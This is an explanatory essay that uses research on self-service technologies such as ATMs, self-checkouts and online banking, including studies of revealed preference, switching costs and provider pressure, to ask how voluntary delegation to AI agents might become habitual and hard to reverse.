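# What Self-Service Technology Predicts About Voluntary Delegation to AI

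## Self-service, automation and delegation

In self-service, customers do part of the work that a shop, bank or airline once paid employees to do. *Self-Service Technologies* (Meuter, Ostrom and colleagues, 2000) defines a self-service technology as a technological interface with which customers produce a service without an employee's direct involvement. The definition covers cash machines, hotel checkout kiosks, automated telephone lines, shopping websites and tax software. The staffed option is the older version of the same service, in which a person does the work or makes the decision.

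Self-service is older than the electronics now used for it. Before the twentieth century, a grocer's clerk typically fetched each item for the customer, weighed out the flour and added up the bill. On 6 September 1916, Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly in Memphis, Tennessee, where customers took goods from the shelves themselves, and by the 1950s about 80% of the American grocery trade worked this way. Self-service took longer to spread among petrol stations. Frank Urich opened a self-service station in Los Angeles in 1947, where attendants on roller skates collected the money, but the large retailers did not copy it. Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, cite an estimate that 1% of American stations offered self-service pumps in 1969, though 80% did by 1997.

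City Bank of New York installed an experimental deposit machine in 1961 but removed it six months later because customers had not accepted it. The cash machine that Barclays opened in Enfield, north London, on 27 June 1967 usually counts as the world's first, and Chemical Bank had one running in New York State by September 1969. Self-checkout dates from July 1986, when a Kroger supermarket near Atlanta let shoppers scan their own goods. By 2000, Meuter and colleagues were asking customers about airline ticketing machines, telephone banking and online share dealing, and they cited a 1996 figure that almost half of retail banking transactions took place without a teller. Airport check-in kiosks also spread, and in 2012 Royal Bank of Scotland began letting customers withdraw cash with a smartphone code instead of a card.

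### Moving work and moving judgement

People use the word "automation" for very different changes. Sometimes work passes from an employee to the customer, and sometimes to a machine. With AI, the judgement about what to do can also pass to the machine.

Self-service petrol pumps are the clearest case of work passing to the customer. The driver does the pumping that an attendant used to do, and it takes the same few minutes. Basker and colleagues call this customer-employee substitution and distinguish it from true automation, which reduces the labour a task needs. Using American census data from 1977 to 1992, they found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump, all else equal. Official productivity figures overstated the gain because they counted attendants' labour but not drivers'. Drivers also lost part of the old service, because attendants used to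 check the oil and belts while the tank filled.

A cash machine does more of the job itself than a petrol pump does. It checks the balance, counts the notes and debits the account, all of which a teller once did. Basker and colleagues still class the two together because the customer now performs a task that belonged to a paid employee. That is reasonable, since few devices are purely self-service or purely automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, and a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The cash machine carries out the withdrawal, but the customer still decides whether to make one and for how much.

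Booking a trip can involve self-service, automation and delegation. A traveller used to telephone a travel agent, who looked up flights, compared them, suggested one and issued the ticket. On a booking website, some of that work moves to the traveller, who looks up and compares flights, and some moves to software, which searches the fares and issues the ticket. One person whom Meuter and colleagues surveyed was pleased to have found a cheaper fare through automated ticketing than by calling a travel agent. A traveller who tells an AI agent (a program that plans and takes actions on a user's behalf) to arrange a week somewhere warm in March for under £800 also hands over judgement, because the agent picks the destination, flight and hotel, and pays for them.

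Travel agents exercised judgement on their customers' behalf long before computers did, and booking websites returned much of it to the traveller. In this respect, an AI agent reduces the say over the choice that self-service gave customers. Any lessons about habit and staffing from the history of pumps and checkouts come mostly from machines that left the decision with the customer.

Delegation means handing a task, or the judgement it requires, to someone or something else. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, explain why the two are hard to separate when the recipient is an AI agent. Older automated systems worked through a fixed set of actions, but an AI agent works from a loose instruction in ordinary language, so the user also gives it discretion over what the instruction means, which steps to take and how to report on them. The agent can finish the job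 in a way the user never wanted. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that delegation assigns responsibility and authority, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome.

Tomašev and colleagues also treat autonomy and monitoring as separate dimensions. A traveller can give an agent broad discretion and watch every step, or give it a narrow instruction and never look at the result. Oversight, the practical ability of people to check, correct and stop what a machine does, belongs to monitoring. A right to cancel does little to help someone who has a non-refundable ticket or who notices the charge a month later. Tomašev and colleagues therefore ask how hard a task is to verify and whether anyone can undo it. They also borrow from management theory the idea of a span of control, the number of workers one manager can effectively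 manage, and ask how many AI agents one human expert could reliably oversee without excessive fatigue.

### From a free choice to a loss of control

The history of self-service suggests a sequence that delegation to AI might follow. People choose the machine freely, then using it becomes a habit and going back becomes harder. Firms then cut the staffed option because fewer customers use it. Meanwhile, people check the results of the tasks they have delegated less and less. Across a whole society, these choices leave people without control over decisions that matter to them, even though nobody seized it. Researchers call this outcome gradual disempowerment. Any of these steps could happen without leading to the next, so each needs its own evidence.

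The first step requires voluntary adoption, which means choosing the machine while a usable staffed option is available on comparable terms. Use is forced when the staffed option is gone, or when the firm has made it too expensive or too slow. Plain usage figures combine the two. Designs like that of Bateson's 1985 study, as described by Meuter and colleagues, provide better evidence. Bateson controlled for the usual savings of money and time and found that a significant group of people still chose to serve themselves.

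Habit is harder to identify. Detecting it requires records of the same people over a long period, ideally one in which the machine loses its original advantage, for example because a discount ends or the queue at the counter disappears. If people keep using the machine anyway, the reason may be habit or a switching cost, which is the money, time or effort needed to leave a provider or a way of doing things. They may also have come to like the machine, which would be no cause for concern.

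Evidence about the decline of staffed service has to come from firm data, such as branch closures, opening hours and attendants per pump. The order of events matters a lot. A bank that closes its counters after customers have moved to the app is responding to their choices, while a bank that closes them first is forcing customers to use the app. A year later, the app's share of transactions could be the same at both banks.

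To show that people supervise a machine less over time, researchers would have to compare how often people check it with how often it goes wrong, and track both over months of use. Self-service provides little evidence on this because a driver, for example, has no reason to supervise a petrol pump beyond glancing at the price. The evidence must come from other settings, mainly from people whose job is to watch automated systems.

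The loss of collective control is the step in the argument with the least evidence. The self-service record contains no case of it. Showing that each person delegated willingly would not show that the combined result is a loss, let alone that nobody could reverse it. A convincing case would have to show that possible sources of correction, such as regulators, courts or rival firms that keep human staff, were weakening too. Without such evidence, the step rests on argument and on analogies with smaller cases.

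### What a choice reveals

It matters whether a choice is free, and economists have studied when a choice shows what somebody wants. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) describes the two usual methods. Researchers can observe what people do in real life (revealed preference) or ask them what they would do in a hypothetical situation (stated preference). A shopper's stated and revealed preferences differ if she tells an interviewer that she would always rather have a cashier but walks past an open till to the self-checkout every week.

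Behaviour usually gets the benefit of the doubt, and there is recent support for that. In the experiment behind *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI agent had to predict people's choices, either from what they had told it about their preferences or from choices that they had made earlier. On average the earlier choices served it better, and as few as two of them could match the predictive value of the statements. (The yardstick was itself a set of choices, which gives behaviour something of a home advantage.)

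But behaviour reveals a preference only if the person had an alternative. In the simplest formal version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, option X counts as at least as good as option Y for a person if they choose X from some set of options that also contains Y. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) adds that the consumer must have been able to afford Y. If a bank has shut all its branches, its customers' use of the app doesn't show that they prefer it to a branch. Likewise, New Jersey has banned self-service pumps since 1949, so a driver there who lets an attendant fill the tank hasn't shown a preference for being served.

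If the self-checkout has no line and the only open till has a fifteen-minute wait, a shopper who scans her own goods shows only that she prefers the machine to a cashier plus the wait. She might still choose the cashier if the waits were equal. The definition of voluntary adoption therefore requires that both options be available on comparable terms. How comparable the terms must be is a matter of judgement, and many real cases are borderline.

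Even when people have real alternatives, their choices may not reflect their interests. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes the preferences that would explain a person's behaviour from those that represent the person's actual interests. The two tend to differ under five conditions: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. The paper's best-known evidence comes from retirement savings plans at four companies. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% had. Employees could join or stay out under either rule, and only the result of doing nothing changed. An AI assistant that is switched on by default could gain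 users in much the same way.

Their point about timing also applies to delegation. Suppose a task takes 4 units of effort now and brings 6 units of benefit one period later, and a person gives anything in the future half weight. Well in advance, both effort and benefit lie in the future, so the task is worth −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1, and the person plans to do it. When the time comes, the effort is immediate and the task is worth −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, so the person puts it off, and would do so again next time. Beshears and colleagues have saving and investment in mind, but checking an AI agent's bookings, or keeping up the skill to make them oneself, has the same structure. Someone could sincerely intend to do it and never do it, and their behaviour alone would not show which of the two preferences, to do it or to put it off, is the real one.

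Good behavioural evidence on delegation, then, requires that people be free to delegate or not, with no push toward either. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, came fairly close. They gave 73 undergraduates sixteen small jobs in a web application, such as editing a post or deleting a user, and logged what they did. One group had only the ordinary menus and forms. Another also had an AI assistant, with no instruction about which to use, and a third was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Differences between individuals accounted for roughly half of the variation in how much people used the assistant, and the instruction raised average use only modestly. People used the assistant about as often for risky jobs, such as deleting things, as for looking things up. The authors caution that message counts cannot distinguish careful use from careless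 use. Because the alternative to the assistant was doing the job oneself, the experiment cannot show how people choose between an AI and another person.

Once the staffed option has gone, surveys are the only way to find out whether people would want it back, because their behaviour can no longer show it. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* notes that well-designed questions have some power to predict actual choices, although worries about systematic bias remain.

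Changing preferences further complicate both methods. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) examines people who want comfort from another person but turn to an AI because nobody is available. The AI's support was better only when people had chosen it, but receiving it shifted their preferences even when they had not. The paper reports a 28-day study of 981 participants, conducted with OpenAI, in which daily conversations shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Someone who had no choice in March may therefore choose the AI freely in June, and a researcher who starts counting in June will record this as voluntary adoption.

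## Why people choose a machine when a person is available

Someone choosing between a machine and a cashier has to weigh how long each will take, how likely the machine is to fail, how much trouble a failure would cause, and whether she wants to deal with a person. A simple rule is to put a dollar value on each. Suppose the machine saves her 3 minutes and she values her time at $0.30 a minute ($18 an hour), for a saving of $0.90. The machine fails on 5% of visits, and she would pay $6 to avoid the delay and annoyance of a failure, so failures take away an average of 0.05 × $6 = $0.30 a visit. That leaves the machine with a $0.60 advantage, so she uses it unless human contact is worth more than $0.60 to her.

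In symbols, she chooses the machine when

*v* × *t* − *p* × *c* > *h*

where *t* is the number of minutes saved, *v* is the value of a minute, *p* is the chance of a failure and *c* is its cost. The last term, *h*, is what a person's service is worth to her apart from time and failures. It is negative for someone who would rather avoid staff or who enjoys doing the job herself. A discount for using the machine would add to the left side, and any extra effort would subtract from it.

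The figures are invented, and shoppers don't actually do this calculation. But most studies of self-service measure only one or two of these terms, so it is easy to mistake a finding about one term for an explanation of the whole choice.

### Serving yourself with nothing to save

John Bateson's *Self-Service Consumer* (1985) comes closest to isolating *h*, because customers had nothing to save by serving themselves, which makes *v* × *t* zero. With the failure figures above, the left side of the rule is then −$0.30, so a customer should go to the person unless her *h* is below that. She would have to be willing to pay at least 30 cents a visit to serve herself. A sizeable group chose self-service anyway. Bitner, Faranda and colleagues (1997) add in *Customer contributions and roles in service delivery* that Bateson also found a group with no interest in self-service. So *h* is negative for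 some people and positive for others, and an average would describe neither group well.

Only part of Bateson's evidence concerns machines. Meuter and colleagues point out that his work and a related 1981 study by Langeard and colleagues used six self-service scenarios between them, only two of which involved technology: using a cash machine and buying traveller's cheques from an automated machine. Low-technology self-service at the time included using a hotel vending machine instead of room service. The result therefore shows that some people like doing things for themselves, not necessarily that they like machines. Because these were scenarios, the studies measured only what people said they would choose.

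*Consumer Expectations of Technology-Based Self-Service Options* (Dabholkar, 1996) examined how customers judged a proposed touch screen for ordering fast food. It tested whether they considered the device's particular attributes (speed, ease of use, reliability, enjoyment and control) or relied on their general feelings about technology and about dealing with staff. The attributes predicted their evaluations better, and enjoyment and control had more influence than speed.

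Dabholkar, Bobbitt and Lee (2003), in *Understanding consumer motivation and behavior related to self-scanning in retailing*, found similar factors among shoppers who scan their own goods. *Self service technology*, a review of 31 articles by Nysveen and Pedersen (2011), lists control, enjoyment, reliability and ease of use among the significant factors in that study. Across the review, enjoyment (or fun) and control were each significant in three studies of people's attitude to self-service or their use of it. These counts show which factors recur, but not how large their effects are.

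At a supermarket, control can mean something quite specific. Kerem and Saar (2020), in *Consumer acceptance of self-service checkouts in Estonian retail market*, interviewed ten regular users of self-checkout. Some told stories of cashiers who had entered the wrong product code or the wrong quantity. Others liked the handheld scanner because its running total kept them within their budget. One said that a trip seemed shorter even when it wasn't, because she was never standing idle. (All ten were women whom the authors had found through their own networks, so this is illustration more than measurement.)

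Self-service gives customers control because they do the job themselves, so preferring it does not by itself predict that they will want to delegate to AI.

### Saving time, and what a failure costs

Most customers see some advantage in using the machine, and the one they mention most is saving time. Meuter and colleagues asked people to describe one memorable experience, good or bad, with a self-service technology of their choice. A thousand people replied. After discarding vague answers, the researchers had 823 incidents, 459 satisfying and 364 dissatisfying, which judges sorted by what had pleased or annoyed the customer. In 68% of the satisfying incidents, the machine was better than the alternative. This group covers six of the reasons below: time, ease, hours, money, place and avoiding staff.

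| What stood out | Share of incidents | Where it enters the choice rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfying incidents** | | |
| Saved time | 30% | Minutes saved |
| Did its job | 21% | A failure that didn't happen |
| Easy to use | 16% | Effort |
| Met an urgent need | 11% | Value of a minute |
| Available at any hour | 8% | Often no person to choose |
| Saved money | 6% | Discount |
| Available anywhere | 5% | Minutes saved on travel |
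| Avoided staff | 3% | Value of human contact |
| **Dissatisfying incidents** | | |
| The technology failed | 43% | Failure |
| The service had a poor design | 19% | A cost on every visit |
| Something went wrong afterwards | 17% | Failure |
| The technology had a poor design | 17% | A cost on every visit |
| The customer made a mistake | 4% | Failure |

In some of the satisfying incidents, the only alternative to the machine was waiting until the next day. One respondent, whose son had wrecked the car, needed cash for a tow truck when the banks were closed. Another was comparing computers online at two in the morning. These incidents show why people value self-service, but not whether the same people would choose a machine over an available cashier.

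The 3% figure also probably understates how many customers want to avoid staff, because the judges put each incident in only one category. A driver who liked both the speed of paying at the pump and not having to talk to anyone would probably count under time. The 3% includes only people for whom avoiding staff was the most memorable part.

The survey's 43% can't be used as *p*, the chance of failure, because people chose which experience to describe, and a machine that swallows a bank card is easier to remember than one that works. The survey does show how people react to different kinds of failure. The researchers combined several questions about using the service again and recommending it into a score out of seven. The score averaged 6.42 after a satisfying incident, 4.62 after a technology failure, and 3.66 after a problem with the design of the service, such as an online shop that would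 deliver only to the cardholder's own address. Meuter and colleagues think that customers forgive a breakdown because they expect one now and then, while a bad design will still be there next time. The rule leads to the same conclusion, because one breakdown barely changes a sensible estimate of *p*, while a bad design lowers the machine's value at every visit.

When something goes wrong, customers who complain mostly turn to a person. About half of those with a dissatisfying incident complained, and of the 147 who said how, 43% telephoned a customer service representative and 40% went to the premises. The cost of a failure therefore depends partly on the staff the machine was meant to replace. If an employee can retrieve a swallowed card within minutes, a failure may cost about $6. If nobody is there and the cost rises to $20, the expected cost of failure is 0.05 × $20 = $1.00, which is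 more than the $0.90 the machine saves. A customer may therefore choose the machine because a person is available to help if it fails.

All of these percentages come from an unusual group. The respondents belonged to an online panel of more than a million people who had agreed to answer surveys for cash prizes or other incentives, at a time when people who were online tended to be fairly comfortable with technology. They were somewhat younger than the American population, with more education and higher incomes. They also needed a memorable experience with a machine to take part, which excluded anyone who had always refused to use one. Meuter and colleagues say the figures describe only this sample. The survey also asked what had pleased people afterwards, which could differ from why they chose the machine.

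*Choosing self-service technologies or interpersonal services* (2011) surveyed 525 passengers at a European airport who could check in at a kiosk or at a staffed counter. Their choice depended most on how crowded the place felt to them. It also depended on their need for interaction with staff and on role clarity, which means knowing what one is supposed to do. Technology readiness, a person's general disposition toward new technology, had no significant effect.

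The obvious explanation for the effect of crowding is the queue. If the counter in the example has an extra five-minute wait, the machine saves 8 minutes, worth $2.40, or $2.10 after subtracting the expected cost of failure. Passengers who would pay $1 or $2 to deal with a person will now use the kiosk, even though their preferences haven't changed. An airline could produce the same shift by removing an employee from the counter, which begins to look like forced use.

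Crowding may also make people anxious about using a machine in front of others. Nysveen and Pedersen describe a 2002 study by Dabholkar and Bagozzi that used perceived crowding as a proxy for this social anxiety. The more anxious people were, the more the machine's ease of use and fun affected their attitude to it. A crowd can make the counter slower and the kiosk more intimidating, and the airport survey gives only the combined effect.

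### Buying without having to ask

People may not know how much a clerk's presence affects them, or may not want to admit it. *The Effect of Social Interaction on Economic Transactions* (Goldfarb, McDevitt and colleagues, 2014) looked for this effect in people's purchases.

Their best evidence comes from Systembolaget, the Swedish state monopoly that sells wine, spirits and strong beer. Until 1989 its customers ordered at a counter, and a clerk fetched the bottles from a storeroom. To test self-service, the company picked 14 fairly isolated towns with one shop each and matched them in seven pairs by population, local economy and alcohol sales. Between 1991 and 1995 it converted one randomly chosen shop in each pair to self-service. Prices stayed in line with those in the unconverted shops, and the range stayed largely the same. The shops had no competitors, and Swedish law banned advertising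 for these drinks.

Sales rose by roughly 20% in the converted shops relative to the others. More importantly, the mix of products changed. Goldfarb and colleagues classed a product as hard to pronounce if Systembolaget's menu printed a phonetic guide beside its name, which it did for 78% of French products but only 4% of Swedish ones. These products made up about 20% of sales before the change, and their share grew by 1.7 percentage points, or about 8%. The growth came from less popular products. The format made no detectable difference among the best-known quarter, whose names customers had presumably learned to say.

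Embarrassment is a natural explanation, but shoppers who can browse may also notice bottles they would never have thought to ask for. The study tried to rule this out by excluding French products and by looking only at short names, which are easier to remember, and the effect persisted. It could not rule out that customers feared the clerk would misunderstand them. The overall rise in sales is even harder to attribute to embarrassment, since impulse buying could also produce it.

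For their second case, Goldfarb and colleagues used 160,168 orders from a pizza restaurant that added a basic website to its telephone and counter service in January 2009. They compared online and telephone orders from the same households, using only households that had ordered at least ten times and had bought both before and after the website opened. On average, items ordered online had about 14% more instructions, such as extra or half toppings, and 3% more calories, or about 50 more on an item of roughly 1,700. Double and triple helpings of bacon increased more than ten times as much as double and triple helpings of vegetables.

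"Double bacon" is as easy to say on the telephone as it is to select on a website, which counts against convenience or fear of being misunderstood as the main reason. The pattern also held among customers using coupons, which came attached to a menu, so seeing more options online probably doesn't explain it. Still, households chose when to use the website, and some may have gone there because they already wanted something that would be awkward to order by phone. The Swedish experiment avoids that problem because the company chose which shops to convert.

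Swedish customers still paid a clerk, and somebody still delivered the pizza, but customers no longer had to ask a person for what they wanted. In terms of the rule, the two cases suggest that *h* varies with the purchase as well as with the person. Somebody may enjoy a chat over an ordinary order and prefer a screen for an embarrassing one. The cases don't show how many people would choose the machine to avoid embarrassment. The Swedish shoppers didn't choose their shop's format, and only about 9% of the restaurant's orders came through its website once it was open. Customers who had previously made the most complicated orders were no more likely than others to switch.

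### The first try

So far the rule has covered only customers who already know how to use the machine. A newcomer has to spend time learning before she gets any benefit. If learning takes 10 minutes, worth $3.00, and the machine is then $0.60 better per visit, a customer who doesn't care about human contact needs five visits to break even. If she gives future benefits half weight, as in the model of procrastination that Beshears and colleagues describe, she needs ten. One shopper whom Kerem and Saar interviewed had often meant to try the handheld scanner on the next visit, when there would be time to read the instructions, and then forgot.

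*Choosing among Alternative Service Delivery Modes* (Meuter, Bitner and colleagues, 2005) studied this first try using people's actual behaviour when they could choose how to get a service. Customers' role clarity (knowing what they had to do), motivation and ability helped to predict whether they tried the machine. The paper calls these factors mediators, meaning that other influences work through them. For instance, a machine's advantages make a trial more likely by motivating the customer, and a simpler machine could do so by making her more able to use it. An improvement that leaves non-users as confused as before may therefore attract none of them, even if existing users like it.

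Role clarity and ability affect more than one term of the rule. Someone who doesn't know where to put her card will take longer, so *t* shrinks, and she is more likely to make a mistake, so *p* grows. Motivation is closer to the whole left side of the rule as the customer sees it. The customer's estimate of the machine's performance matters separately from the performance itself, because a person who has never used the machine has only the estimate to go on.

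*Factors Influencing the Acceptance of Self-Service Technologies* (Blut, Wang and Schoefer, 2016) provides the broadest statistical evidence on what makes people accept these machines. This meta-analysis pools results from 96 articles, with 117 separate samples and 103,729 respondents. It finds that many factors influence use together, so testing them one at a time can mislead. Much of their influence comes from how they affect people's beliefs that the machine is useful and easy to use. A study that ignores these beliefs may underestimate the other factors.

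The two beliefs also share causes, since several things that make a machine seem useful also make it seem easy to use, and vice versa. This makes it hard to estimate the weight of each term in the rule separately, because a change meant to save time may also alter how much effort and risk people expect.

The links also depend on whether the machine is a kiosk or a website, whether people use it in public or in private, whether it carries out a transaction or helps them help themselves, and whether they use it for pleasure or for a practical purpose. They vary with national culture too, including how far people in a country tolerate uncertainty. A finding from airport kiosks may therefore not apply to home banking, let alone to an AI assistant.

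The meta-analysis offers less evidence about the choice between a machine and a person than its size suggests. Researchers in this field often measure acceptance by asking about attitudes or intentions, and a customer can think a kiosk is useful and easy to use but still prefer the counter. That may help explain why general attitudes to technology were significant in three of the studies that Nysveen and Pedersen reviewed, while technology readiness did not predict what the airport passengers did. The measures weren't identical, though, so the difference could have other causes.

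### People who refuse the machine

Kerem and Saar report that on an average weekday evening in a large Estonian supermarket, it was not unusual to see 10 to 15 people queuing at each staffed till while the self-checkout area was empty. If the queue took 15 minutes, skipping it would be worth $4.50 at the rate used above, which raises the question of why people stayed in it.

Kerem and Saar interviewed five people who had never used self-checkout or had tried it once and given up, then went shopping with each person twice, once with a handheld scanner and once using a self-scan till. Before these trips, the non-users didn't associate self-checkout with saving time, partly because they counted the time needed to learn it. They also imagined many things going wrong that they wouldn't know how to handle. One 24-year-old preferred the ordinary till for fear of getting stuck: "I do not want to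 feel pressure from others staring at me."

This kind of fear can outweigh the time saved even if a shopper has no particular liking for cashiers. If failing in front of a queue adds $12 of embarrassment to the $6 of delay and annoyance in the original example, the expected cost of failure becomes 0.05 × $18 = $0.90, which cancels the saving. The saving also disappears if she isn't embarrassed but believes that the machine fails 15% of the time instead of 5%.

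Such people were probably scarce in the online panel that Meuter and colleagues surveyed, whose members accepted any of the blame in only about one in six dissatisfying incidents. Bitner and colleagues had expected more self-blame, because they thought customers who help produce a service would feel partly responsible when it fails. Meuter and colleagues suggest that less experienced users might blame themselves more. If so, the survey understates how badly a failure affects the people most likely to avoid machines.

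Two of the five Estonian non-users denied being afraid and insisted that their choice was rational, and they may have been right. A 45-year-old who tried the self-scan till found it easy enough but didn't see why one should load a trolley, unload it to scan everything and then pack the bags when a cashier could do the job much faster. If the extra work feels like a cost of $0.70 a visit, it outweighs the machine's $0.60 advantage.

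Some people object to self-service on principle as well as because of the effort. Bitner and colleagues trace a line of management research that encourages firms to treat customers as "partial" employees to raise productivity. A customer who sees self-checkout in those terms may resent doing a job the shop used to pay somebody for, and may refuse even when it would be quicker. She might want a discount, or refuse even if offered one. Her objection has some economic basis, since the official productivity figures for petrol stations left out the drivers' labour. But the evidence that resentment is a common motive is weaker than the evidence for fear or inconvenience. The complaints that Kerem and Saar quote are about effort, risk and doubtful benefits, not wages.

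Some people also simply like being served by a person. Some of the Estonian non-users valued talking to the staff, and need for interaction affected the choice at the airport. A 1992 Dabholkar study found that it also affected attitudes to ordering fast food by computer. In the 2002 study by Dabholkar and Bagozzi, a machine's ease of use and fun affected attitudes more among people with a strong need for interaction, so some of them may accept a better machine.

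The Estonian shopping trips give a rough idea of which objections fade with experience. With a researcher there to explain it, three of the five shoppers found the handheld scanner surprisingly easy. One of them, aged 20, noticed on the way in who was last in the queue for the ordinary till, and had finished scanning and packing by the time that person was about to pay. The other two used the scanner without difficulty but still thought a cashier would have been faster. Three of the five said afterwards that they intended to use self-checkout. Five people are far too few to estimate a rate, and an intention reported to a friendly researcher may not last. Even so, some of the refusal clearly came from never having had any help.

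A shop can't tell these groups apart by counting the customers at its staffed tills. Someone who fears the machine may need only one guided visit to start using it, but someone who values chatting with the cashier at $5 would stay in the queue even if the machine in the example never failed, because it would save her only $0.90.

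## How a free choice becomes hard to reverse

A customer who freely chose a machine may later find it hard to go back to staffed service. She has spent time setting it up and learning to use it, and it has become part of her routine. The provider may also have made staffed service slower or more expensive, or removed it.

### What the customer has already put in

Suppose a customer needs 24 minutes to learn her bank's website and 36 minutes to enter the details of everyone she pays. At the $0.30 a minute used earlier, that hour costs her $18. Any other bank's website would have taken about as long, so the hour didn't affect which bank she chose. A year later, she would have to spend another hour only if she switched banks. If a rival is better by $1 a month, switching would take 18 months to pay off, or 36 months if she gives future benefits half weight, so she could easily stay with a bank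 she wouldn't choose today.

A customer who switches banking websites loses the details she entered, but she can still use some of what she learned, because one banking website works much like another. Habit can keep her from switching even when she would lose nothing by it. Someone who has paid at the pump every week for years may no longer consider paying the attendant.

The hour she spent on set-up makes it harder to leave the bank, but she can still use one of its tellers for free. Most of the evidence on switching costs is about leaving a provider, so it shows only indirectly whether people could stop using the machine.

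### Satisfied customers and stuck customers

Several studies had found that self-service customers were more loyal than others, which could mean either that they liked the service or that leaving was too much trouble. Buell, Campbell and Frei (2009), in *Are Self-Service Customers Satisfied or Stuck?*, tried to separate the two explanations using the records of 26,924 customers of a large American bank. They counted each customer's transactions in 2003 through six channels: tellers, telephone staff, cash machines, an automated telephone line, online banking and online bill payment. Each customer had also rated the bank from 1 to 5 in a telephone survey within a day of visiting a branch. At the end of 2004, they checked which customers had closed all their accounts and found that about 6% had.

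The researchers predicted that online bill payment and online banking would make customers less likely to switch banks. Online bill payment requires customers to type in their payees, and online banking requires them to learn one bank's website. Cash machines and automated telephone lines work in much the same way at every bank, so a customer who switches has little to set up or learn again.

The study uses a mediation model to make three estimates, each adjusted for factors such as age, account balances and years with the bank. The first two test whether customers who use a channel more are more satisfied and whether they are more likely to stay. The third again tests whether they are more likely to stay, but compares customers who are equally satisfied. If people stay because they like the channel, the link between using it and staying should shrink in the third estimate. Any link that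 remains must have another cause.

Customers who relied more on self-service were neither more nor less satisfied than those who relied on staff. But a customer who did everything through the two online channels was 3.27 percentage points more likely to stay than one who dealt only with staff. Among equally satisfied customers, the difference was 3.29 points. The published figures imply that an extra point of satisfaction raised the chance of staying by about 1.6 percentage points, and that the online customer was about 0.012 points less satisfied. In percentage points, the total therefore splits up as

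3.27 = 3.29 + (−0.012 × 1.6)

so satisfaction explains practically none of it. Use of cash machines and the automated line had no detectable link with staying. Taken separately, bill payment had a larger effect (4.9 points) than online banking (1.9 points), as one would expect if typing in payees is the bigger chore.

A difference of 3.3 points is large when 6% of customers leave, but it applies to someone who moves all her banking from staff to a website, which hardly anyone does. The average customer made about 12% of transactions through online banking and 2% through bill payment. Someone who moved 30% of her transactions online would be about one percentage point more likely to stay.

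Buell and colleagues call the remainder switching costs because it appeared in the two channels where they had predicted it and not in the other two. This is a reasonable inference, but they never measured the time or effort of leaving. People who already expect to stay for years have more reason to type in their payees, so the intention to stay could explain their use of bill payment. A single question about overall satisfaction may also miss some of what people like about a service. Because every customer in the sample had recently visited a branch, the study may underrepresent people who bank only by machine.

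The heaviest users, those in the top 5% for their use of any one channel, complicate the result. Buell and colleagues found that the heaviest users of self-service channels were slightly more satisfied than other customers, by 0.05 points. Of the heaviest users of the two online channels, 94.8% stayed, compared with 91.8% of the heaviest users of cash machines and the automated line. If repetition alone kept people at a bank, the second group should rarely have left. They may have had a strong habit but been able to continue it at another bank's cash machine. Once the researchers accounted for satisfaction, the heaviest users of online banking were no more likely to stay than other customers, possibly because learning another website is easy for them.

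Campbell and Frei (2009), in *Cost Structure, Customer Profitability, and Retention Implications of Self-Service Distribution Channels*, address part of the selection problem. They also found that online banking customers of a large American bank were more likely to stay over one, two and three years. The link remained when they used instrumental variables, a technique that relies on a factor that affects whether people go online but does not otherwise affect whether they stay. Such a factor is difficult to find, and the result depends on it, but the finding makes it less likely that the link exists only because loyal customers chose the website.

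Online banking may have made these customers less likely to leave the bank, but the same study shows that it did not replace their dealings with staff. After adopting it, active users made about 9% more branch transactions and 4% more calls to staff than they otherwise would have, while their use of the automated telephone line fell by 59%. They were also checking their accounts more often, which may have given them more to ask about.

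*The Value of Self-Service* (Scherer, Wünderlich and Von Wangenheim, 2015), which followed customers for longer, found that relying entirely on machines can even make them more likely to leave a firm. The relationship between leaving and the ratio of self-service to personal service was U-shaped. Customers who used a mixture were the least likely to leave, and those at either extreme were more likely to. This may be compatible with the bank data, because Buell and colleagues fitted straight lines. A straight line through a U can look flat, which is roughly what they found for self-service as a whole. Customers who use both may stay because they would lose their set-up work as well as an employee they know, or they may just have more business with the firm.

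The strength of these ties varies between industries. *The Impact of Service Characteristics on the Switching Costs-Customer Loyalty Link*, a meta-analysis, finds that the effect of switching costs on loyalty depends on the characteristics of the service. A supermarket customer who has learned one self-checkout can probably use another shop's within minutes. An AI assistant that has stored a user's contacts, files and preferences is more like an online bank account, which is harder to leave. A user who has also lost the skill to do the job herself would find it even harder to stop using the assistant.

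### Pressure from the provider

When customers use the machine in addition to the staff, the provider may save nothing. Campbell and Frei estimated that a bank's monthly cost of serving an active user rose about 18% after the user took up online banking, mainly because customers made many more transactions. An online transaction cost the bank only 9% as much as one at a branch, but customers made about ten a month. The estimate assumes that the bank eventually adjusts its staff and equipment to demand. A bank in this position has a reason to discourage visits to the teller, and it can do so more freely when customers would find it troublesome to leave.

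Providers can apply this pressure gently or harshly. *Customer Responses to Channel Migration Strategies Toward the E-channel* (Trampe, Konuş and Verhoef, 2014) compared four degrees of it in an experiment with 318 members of a Dutch online panel. Each participant read an imaginary letter from their own bank introducing an online chat service for questions that customers had previously asked by telephone. In one version, the telephone line stayed open and free. In the others, customers got a €10 discount for registering for the chat, had to pay €10 to keep using the telephone, or learned that the line would close. Participants then rated statements such as "The letter from my bank made me feel annoyed" on a seven-point scale. The table places their average scores on a wider scale of pressure.

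| What the provider does | Example | Average resentment (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the new option and changes nothing else | Free telephone line stays open | 3.30 |
| Rewards people for using it | €10 discount, cheaper self-service petrol | 3.78 |
| Charges for the old option | €10 charge, $3 fee to see a bank teller | 5.21 |
| Makes staff slower to reach | Fewer open tills | Not tested |
| Removes the staffed option but keeps help available | Ticket machine with an employee to call | Not tested |
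| Removes the staffed option | Telephone line closes, ticket counter closes | 5.60 |

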